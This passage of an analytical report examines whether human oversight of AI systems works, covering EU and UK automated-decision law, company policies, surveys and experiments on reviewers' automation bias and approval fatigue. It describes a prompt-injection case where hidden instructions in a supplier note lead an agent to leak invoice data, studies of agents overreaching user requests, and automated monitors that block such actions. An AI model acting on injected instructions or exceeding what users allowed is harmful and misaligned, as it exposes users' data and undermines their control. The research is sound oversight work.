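A regulator enforcing these articles would have to determine whether oversight works or only appears to. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to do this. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to check whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. A firm could pass on every point while its overseer missed most errors. The second is to observe overseers at work for a set period and measure how many faulty outputs they detect and correct. This gives direct evidence, but it takes money and expertise, and a firm might have to repeat it after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

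Automation bias is also difficult to prove in individual cases. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision is rarely enough, since careful reviewers also make mistakes. They expect courts to rely on experts, who might examine time stamps for signs of inattention. A series of approvals four seconds apart, for example, would suggest that the reviewer wasn't paying attention.

Sometimes the parties will not agree on what counts as an error. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider of a hiring system treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The output fails the provider's test, but the employer might still judge the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use neither standard, so an overseer who lets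 the list through has not clearly failed.

Firms' own records may contain much less than any of this would require. IAPP reports that teams preparing for Article 26(2) tend to point to an organizational chart and assume it is enough.

### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

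Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so firms have a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process. If that person genuinely makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. Courts have had to decide how much the person must do for the decision to count as human.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ because of negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

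The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this defense. If only the lender decides, SCHUFA does not have to explain the decision, and the lender cannot because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's position and held, as the National Law Review reports, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the crucial fact, that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

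The lender had what economists call formal authority, and the court asked who had real authority. It relied on something close to an override rate, which alone cannot show whether the lender sensibly trusted the score or neglected to check it. That distinction matters less to the rejected applicant than whether someone can explain the refusal. The ruling places the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score works.

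The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in a case decided on 4 April 2023 and described in the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the court that software first detected suspicious activity by applying dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision under protocols that required them to consider other facts as well.

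The court found that the decision was exclusively automated for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made actual human intervention plausible. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, summarizes the court's view of Uber's reviews as "only a symbolic act".

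Uber's protocol described the kind of review a regulator would want, but it carried little weight without evidence of what the reviewers had done in these cases. A firm that cites human review to defend an agent's decisions would likewise need more than an approver's name in a log. It could show which documents the approver opened, what she added to the agent's findings, and how often she disagreed with it. The interview was also fairly weak evidence, because it showed that someone at Uber had spoken to the driver but not whether that person could have kept the account open. The American lawsuits over insurance denials, described below, raise the same question of what a reviewer's signature proves.

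In the related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, drivers asked for the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that Ola used, and for information about how it allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court had to consider whether the decisions involved had legal consequences for the drivers or otherwise affected them significantly. *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, a talk announcement from IViR at the University of Amsterdam, summarizes the two sets of rulings as recognizing workers' right to their data and to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Without that information, a driver may not know that there is a score to contest or whether anyone reviewed it.

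All three companies used scoring or fraud-detection systems, so the rulings do not establish how Article 22 applies to an agent that gathers evidence, makes a recommendation and carries it out. An agent would seem to make the problem harder, since the deployer's reviewer often sees only what the agent has collected.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a separate reform package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the change, says it would replace a ban that has exceptions with a permission that has conditions. A firm could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the proposal. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed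 on their negotiating position in October 2026 and must now negotiate with the Parliament.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has already moved from prohibiting solely automated decisions to permitting them. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data-protection regulator, describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy.

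Under the new, clearer definition, a firm whose reviewer signs without reading is plainly making automated decisions. But the change also lets the firm make such decisions lawfully in more situations, provided it offers the safeguards, so it has less reason to pretend that a person decided. Some firms may drop reviewers who only sign off, which would at least make their records more accurate.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft released for consultation on 31 March, explains how organizations can tell whether their decisions fall under the new provisions. The legal publisher Chambers summarizes the test for employers as requiring that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. An applicant whom a system rejects at midnight may be able to get a human review on Monday, but that review does not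 make the original rejection a human decision.

The ICO also engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), likewise refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement. This sample cannot represent the whole economy, and recruitment tools are mostly an earlier kind of system than AI agents, built to score and sort. Even so, these findings are more informative than a collection of policies, because the regulator compared what employers did with what the law expects of them.

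### Official guidance and company policies

Agents that pay suppliers, update records or write code often fall outside both the high-risk rules and Article 22. The most detailed official advice for these agents is voluntary. Singapore's framework for agentic AI asks organizations to divide responsibility among the leaders who set the goals and permitted uses, the product teams who design and test the agent, the security staff who protect it, and the users who work with it. It also advises firms to settle responsibilities with outside suppliers.

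Dividing the work this way makes it more likely that no one is responsible for a particular problem. If the product team sets a payment threshold that leaders never discussed, and users assume security staff are watching the payments, every group may have done its assigned job while nobody checks an unusual transfer. A firm would need to write down who handles that transfer and who takes over when that person is away.

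In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology services company Cognizant, says that people must sign off on transactions its internal agents initiate, based on criteria such as legal review, regulations or ethics. As Cognizant comes to trust the agents more, it lets them do more on their own. In some cases, one agent reviews another's work and determines that a transaction needs a human. Any veto that person has covers only the transactions the reviewing agent sends. Control over routine cases therefore depends on how Cognizant configured the reviewing agent and how well the agent recognizes problems.

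Dan Leiva, the founder of an AI advisory firm, told the same publication that companies often say "human in the loop" without giving the human enough authority. He wants each firm to name a person who can stop a process and to ensure that there is no penalty for stopping it. Policy documents rarely include the second condition, and a firm can give employees the right to stop a process while penalizing them through its bonus scheme for doing so.

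### What executives tell surveys

Surveys cover many more firms than such interviews can, though usually in less detail. Deloitte surveyed more than 3,000 business and technology leaders for its 2026 report, *State of AI in the Enterprise*. According to TechTarget, the report found that 74% of companies plan to deploy AI agents within two years, and 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing agents.

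The first figure covers companies' plans and the second covers their current governance, so the gap between them does not show that half of all companies are about to deploy agents without proper control. Some firms without a mature governance model have no agents yet, and may have one in place by the time they do. A more useful figure would be the share with mature governance among firms whose agents can already spend money or change records.

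The word "mature" is also ambiguous. One executive may use it to mean that the board has approved a policy, another that staff test the agent every month and record what its reviewers miss. Neither answer identifies who can stop the agent or how often anyone does. Surveys that ask whether a company lists agents on its organization chart (discussed below with the experiments on job roles) have the same limitation.

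Even if a survey asked a precise question, the senior executive answering it would have limited knowledge of the answer. Executives know what the policy requires and may have commissioned it, but they don't see how employees approve invoices. An employee who approves every invoice without reading it has little reason to tell them. Executives also have reasons to describe their company favorably, and a few exaggerated answers can distort the result when the true share is low. Suppose 12% of companies had mature governance and all of them said so. If one in ten of the others also claimed to have it, the survey would show 21%.

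Survey sponsors also have a stake in the results. Deloitte advises companies on AI governance, so it could gain business from a finding that four-fifths of companies lack a mature governance model. A company selling agents might prefer the opposite result. Deloitte's interest doesn't make the figure wrong, but a sponsor chooses the questions, the definition of maturity and the headline figures.

Researchers could learn more about how oversight works in practice by asking approvers how many requests they handled last week, how many they refused, what they looked at before deciding, and what happened after their last refusal. These would still be self-reports, and people judge their own attention poorly, so researchers would have to compare the answers with the agent's logs or the results of planted-error tests.

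## Experiments on what human reviewers catch

In experiments on whether people notice a system's errors, reviewers usually miss many of them, though the share they miss varies widely with the task and with what they can see.

Much of this research concerns automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides it into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses what the system missed. The manager makes an error of commission if she pays a forged invoice on the payables agent's recommendation, and an error of omission if she overlooks a changed bank account because the agent's memo lists no discrepancies. With AI agents, the two errors often occur together, because an agent that asks to do something harmful usually gives no warning that it is harmful.

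Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision-support software, according to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained the bias as a problem of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes their analysis as showing that people skip independent checks most often when they already have a lot to think about. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 meta-analysis, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and found that wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. These older systems gave a warning or a recommendation and left the action to a person.

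### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic, an AI company, ran an unusually large test of human approval with Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Under manual review, Claude Code shows the user *permission prompts*, which each ask for approval of one specific action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one routine prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text was different, so approving it did no damage.

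The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

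The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests. Some of the decline may instead have occurred because the testers who got through the most prompts were the quickest to click from the start. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving as well as fatigue. Breaks would help tired reviewers but might do little for those who approve out of habit.

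Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. In ordinary use, unclear prompts are also part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Unclear prompts do not explain the misses by Anthropic's testers if the commands were as clearly dangerous as the company reports.

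The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code or on real projects, and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Developers at work do approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, according to the usage records discussed below, but most of those prompts are probably harmless.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans and promoting the extra output of teams that use it. The experiment's results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't measure how many harmless ones auto mode would have blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems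 themselves, which makes sense only if they review those changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed commands.

People caught far more in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who were from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They had only 18 requests to judge, all in plain language, and no other work to do. More than a third of the requests were also unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Participants may also have allowed some of the overreach deliberately,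 since 88% of those who approved each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

### Checks that could not find the defect

Judging finished work takes more than noticing a suspicious request. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge six short tasks each and a coding agent to write the program. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the built-in checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

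Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. The paper gives no comparable rate for the visible failures but reports that participants readily identified them, which is unsurprising because nobody could submit a program until it passed the checks. The rate for silent defects ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so 39% is not a general estimate of what programmers catch.

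Participants were almost as confident when they had missed the silent defect as when they had fixed it. In the first round, their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 averaged 4.12 when they had missed it and 4.30 when they had fixed it. Across both rounds, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failed tasks that had a valid rating. Asking reviewers whether they are sure would therefore be a poor safeguard. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

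Most of the people who missed defects had done more than the mandatory checks. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants took extra steps, such as running the program again or asking the agent to review its own code. One program had to add up the charges on a gym member's account, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge might not expose this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To choose that test, a person has to read the requirements and work out what might go wrong with refunds.

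Participants ran checks aimed at the task's particular risks in only 40 cases, and 35 of those produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, the participant did not understand what the evidence meant, and in four more the participant recognized the defect but failed to fix it. In the other 26, the participant fixed the defect. Two further defects were found in other ways. Nearly all of these reviewers would look diligent in a log of test runs. An employer or court that relied on such a log could credit them for checks that could not have found the error.

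### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

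Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, the leading diagnosis in those cases was correct about 29 percentage points less often.

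The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then see an AI system's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

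An overseer's job, however, is to catch the system's errors. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the AI system was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so unusually plausible errors may have both made the sources look convincing and changed physicians' minds. In both medical experiments, physicians reviewed advice rather than a chain of completed actions.

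### How far expertise protects a reviewer

Reviewers with more expertise caught more errors in these experiments, but they still missed many. Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employer would therefore do better to choose overseers who know the work than enthusiastic users of the tool.

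*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with a similar pattern, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, the group least affected.

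*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fit their work, and the studies that did find bias under such conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used paid online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. The survey concludes that much of the bias may come from having no incentive to review properly. The radiologists and physicians knew their fields, but no real patient depended on their answers, so these experiments cannot show how much better experts would do if a mistake mattered.

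### Changing the review task

Giving reviewers better evidence has had the clearest effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, an approved recipient. Nothing in the request looks wrong, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

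The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
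| The same facts, organized around what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the added information. Organizing that information may also have helped, but the estimate is compatible with no effect. Better evidence also took longer to review, so a manager with three hundred approvals would need about 80 minutes with the short description and more than two and a half hours with the best display. Even with the best display, she would approve about a quarter of the harmful requests. She might do worse in practice, because harmful requests would be much rarer than the one in two used in the experiment.

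A clearer display can also reassure people without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned a web-browsing agent's record of its steps, adding a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a large technology firm then judged whether the agent's answers were right. They found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% with the old one, and that difference is not meaningful in such a small group. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. In an earlier round, people often defended wrong answers by pointing out that the agent's approach was reasonable.

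Explanations have a similarly mixed record. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research showing that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, the clinicians became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove that loss. The payables manager would probably find a paragraph on why the agent treats a supplier as trustworthy less useful than the old and new bank details side by side.

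Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but does not eliminate it. The dermatology physicians had recorded their own answers first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct ones when the system was wrong. The method is also hard to apply to agents. A manager can decide in advance whether a bill should be paid, but she cannot draft her own version of every twelve-step task. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

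Feedback on past misses may help reviewers catch more defects. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their first three programs had performed, and then fixed 51% of silent defects in the next three tasks, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but recognized more defects. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may account for some of the gain. A visible failure seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people.

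In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for people who were asked to approve each action. The comparison is not fully randomized, because Yan added people to the rule-setting group after the original random assignment. Before the simulated day began, this group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which returned most decisions to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Their few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered.

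Automated checks can leave fewer errors for people to catch. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. Harmful actions went through in 6 of 120 attack runs with the monitor, compared with 52 without it, and the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the monitor, compared with 104 without it. These results support Anthropic's case for automated review without relying on Anthropic's data. However, the monitor detected fewer violations and blocked far more legitimate work when its record of the agent's actions was incomplete.

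### What the experiments leave out

These experiments mostly measure one person's judgment in a single session. At work, a payables manager can ask a clerk whether a supplier has changed banks, but she may also approve a payment because she assumes the clerk has already checked. Colleagues could therefore raise or lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, and experiments on people working alone cannot show which.

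Participants also had no career at stake. Refusing a request did not annoy a superior or delay a supplier, and nobody lost a job because a bad one was approved. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers should not benefit from the outputs they approve, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The experiments on accountability and employer norms, described next, test some of these pressures. Deadlines are also hard to reproduce. A physician with 75 minutes for six cases has a time limit but no other patients waiting. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed findings on time pressure and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

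Finally, participants could reject an output but could not change how the agent would behave for everyone else. If developers at one firm kept meeting the same dangerous command, and each independently had a 13.6% chance of catching it, about six would approve it on average before somebody refused. With 20 developers, the chance that at least one would refuse is about 95%. A refusal that blocks the command only once doesn't help the next developer, who still has a 13.6% chance of catching it. But if the person who refuses can get an administrator to block the command everywhere, even inattentive reviewers can protect the firm from repeated harm, though not from the first few mistakes.

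## Experiments on how job roles and accountability change review

Reviewers at work usually know who produced what they are checking and who will be held accountable for mistakes. Knowing either could change how carefully they check. The manager at the payables firm might read the same memo differently if it came from "the software" than if it came from Heath Ledger, a colleague with a job title and monthly performance reviews. Wiles and colleagues tested this on real managers.

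### AI agents on the organization chart

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, whom a research firm recruited through its network of business experts. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organization chart or a similar chart of who does which work. A third of the sample worked at firms with more than 5,000 employees, so the 23% figure is not an estimate for companies in general.

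About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors: job descriptions for the human resources managers and budgets for the finance managers. Within each group, only the introduction varied, at random. Some read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organization chart. The rest read much the same about Alex, a human employee. No agent took part, so the experiment measured how people review a draft, not how they supervise a chain of actions.

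In the full sample, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on how well managers reviewed, whether they asked for another reviewer, or whom they held responsible. Effects appeared only among managers whose companies already list agents on a chart.

| Outcome | AI-tool label, firms with agents on the chart | Change with AI-employee label, same firms | Change with AI-employee label, full sample |
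|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 | about 0 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | −7 points | about 0 |
| Asked for another reviewer when asking could cost them | 50% | +22 points | +3 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points | −2 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | +3 points |

The F1 score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that marked real errors. It fell by 0.07 from 0.44, or about 16%, which is the paper's headline figure. The share of managers who requested another reviewer rose by 44%, from 50% to 72%.

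The version that the researchers published in *Harvard Business Review* gives a different figure from the paper's 16%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary by the consulting firm where most of the team worked, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers framed AI as an employee. The researchers have not explained the difference, but the two figures probably measure different things. The 18% seems to be the relative drop in the share of errors caught, which fell from 37% to 30% in the paper, or by about 19%. Since the match is not exact, the sample or the statistical adjustment may also have differed. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that a retitled version of the paper from July 2026 still gives 16%.

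More seriously, BCG's summary presents accountability shifts of 9 and 8 points as the result for more than 1,200 managers, although the paper found them only in firms with agents on the chart. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that calling software an employee makes managers in general careless. Among managers at firms without agents on the chart, accuracy was slightly higher with the AI-employee label than with the tool label, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

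The paper does not report that the AI-employee label made managers worry more about AI replacing them, although Rogelberg (2026), in the press article *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, wrote that managers in the AI-employee group worried more. The worry shows up in the survey, among managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate, and those leaders may differ from others in many ways.

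### How far to trust a subgroup

If 23% of the final 813 managers worked at firms with agents on the chart, the subgroup had only about 190 people, or about 60 for each label, so its estimates are imprecise. The label's effect on accuracy was 0.084 worse in these firms than in the others, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true gap could be negligible or about twice the estimate. The evidence for a gap in requests was stronger, at 25 points with a standard error of 9. The gaps in responsibility were significant only at the 10% level.

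Researchers who split a sample in enough ways will eventually find an effect by chance. Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance, but they do not say whether they registered the split by organization chart. They did have a reason to expect a difference there. Following Meyer and Rowan, they argue that a label changes behavior only where the organization's formal structure makes it believable, and a manager whose firm has no AI employees may treat ALEX-3 as a fiction. They also split the sample by daily AI use, industry and firm size, and none of these splits produced the same pattern.

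The firms also differed in other ways. For instance, 43% of respondents at firms with agents on the chart were managers below director level, compared with 30% elsewhere, and the researchers did not test whether rank explained the result. Because they could randomly assign the labels but not whether a firm listed agents on its chart, the experiment supports the claim that the label lowers care among managers in firms that already list agents. It gives much weaker support to the claim that listing an agent would make managers at other firms less careful.

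The labels also differed in more than job title. Managers in the AI-tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool and had used it for these drafts themselves, while ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months and having done the drafting. Familiarity with ALEX-3, or not having produced the drafts themselves, might explain some of the effect on managers. But only about three-quarters of the AI-tool group could correctly say afterwards who had written the documents, and including managers who never noticed the label would make any effect it had look smaller.

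In firms with agents on the organization chart, managers reviewed drafts from the AI agent ALEX-3 less accurately than those from the human employee Alex, although both had been direct reports for six months. The managers were therefore not relaxing simply because a subordinate had done the work.

### Why asking for another reviewer may not help

The managers who caught fewer errors also asked for more help, which looks reassuring. Wiles and colleagues asked managers twice whether they wanted a second review. Nearly everyone did when the request carried no stakes. The second time, a manager who asked for a review would gain three tickets in the study's reward scheme if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lose three if she had caught more. The rise to 72% came on this second question.

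The increase in requests can be read charitably, since the average manager caught well under half of the errors and asking was therefore the right choice for most of them. In these firms, managers' decisions about whether to ask also matched their actual performance better under the AI-employee label. But some of that improvement is probably mechanical, because when most managers miss more than half of the errors, almost any increase in requests makes more of the decisions correct, even if no one has become better at judging her own work.

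The experiment counted requests for a second review but did not measure what a second reviewer would have caught. For a rough estimate, suppose the second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the manager missed, and that managers who ask for a second review are as good at reviewing as those who don't. With the tool label, the manager catches 37% of the errors and sends half of the documents to a second reviewer, and together they catch about 49%. With the AI-employee label, the manager catches 30% and sends on 72% of the documents, and the total is again about 49%. Under these assumptions, the firm pays for 22 more second reviews per hundred documents without catching more errors. If the second reviewer also knows that an AI employee wrote the draft, and also catches only 30% of what the manager missed, the total falls to about 45%.

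It could fall further if the second reviewer assumes that the manager has already checked the work carefully. Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road" because they already felt the work wasn't their job, and her co-author Matthew Kropp told Rogelberg that the requests create work for somebody else. At the payables firm, a manager could forward every awkward packet to the financial controller. The log would then show two names on each of those payments, and if the firm treated escalations as a sign of vigilance, it would record an improvement.

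### Hiring and lending professionals who overrode fair and unfair advice alike

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. The experiment used an older kind of AI system that makes recommendations, not agents. It found a different failure by overseers from the one many people fear, which is simply doing what the machine recommends.

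The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. These people spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for a job. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, then decided how much to pay back. The researchers used these results to train models to predict who would perform well or repay. One version used the applicant's gender and nationality and favored men and Germans. The "fair" version left both out.

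Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two real applicants. A third had no AI, a third had the fair system, and a third had the discriminatory one, with a written explanation of whether it took gender and nationality into account. They earned money based on how well the applicants they chose had performed or how much those applicants had repaid.

The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the project, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Bankers with the discriminatory system chose applicants who repaid about 110 points on average, but would have received 120 if they had always followed its recommendations. Without any AI, the professionals did no better than random selection, and having a system to consult did not improve their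 choices.

These frequent overrides did not make the outcomes fair either. The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair, although they had read how each one worked. Without either system, they had tended to favor women and Germans. The discriminatory system weakened their preference for women and reversed it among male professionals. It also made everyone less likely to choose Italians. The fair system reduced the gender bias but did not change German professionals' bias against Italians.

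A high override rate is as hard for an auditor to interpret as a low one. The reviewers acted independently of the system, rejecting 45% of its strongest recommendations, but their choices were still no more accurate than chance and only partly less biased. The professionals' own accounts would not have helped the auditor, because how much they said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it.

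The experiment did not include an employer, but Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them. The interviewees generally put their company's interests first. Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy, and one asked whose perspective he was supposed to take, since "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had any organized way to prevent discrimination. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

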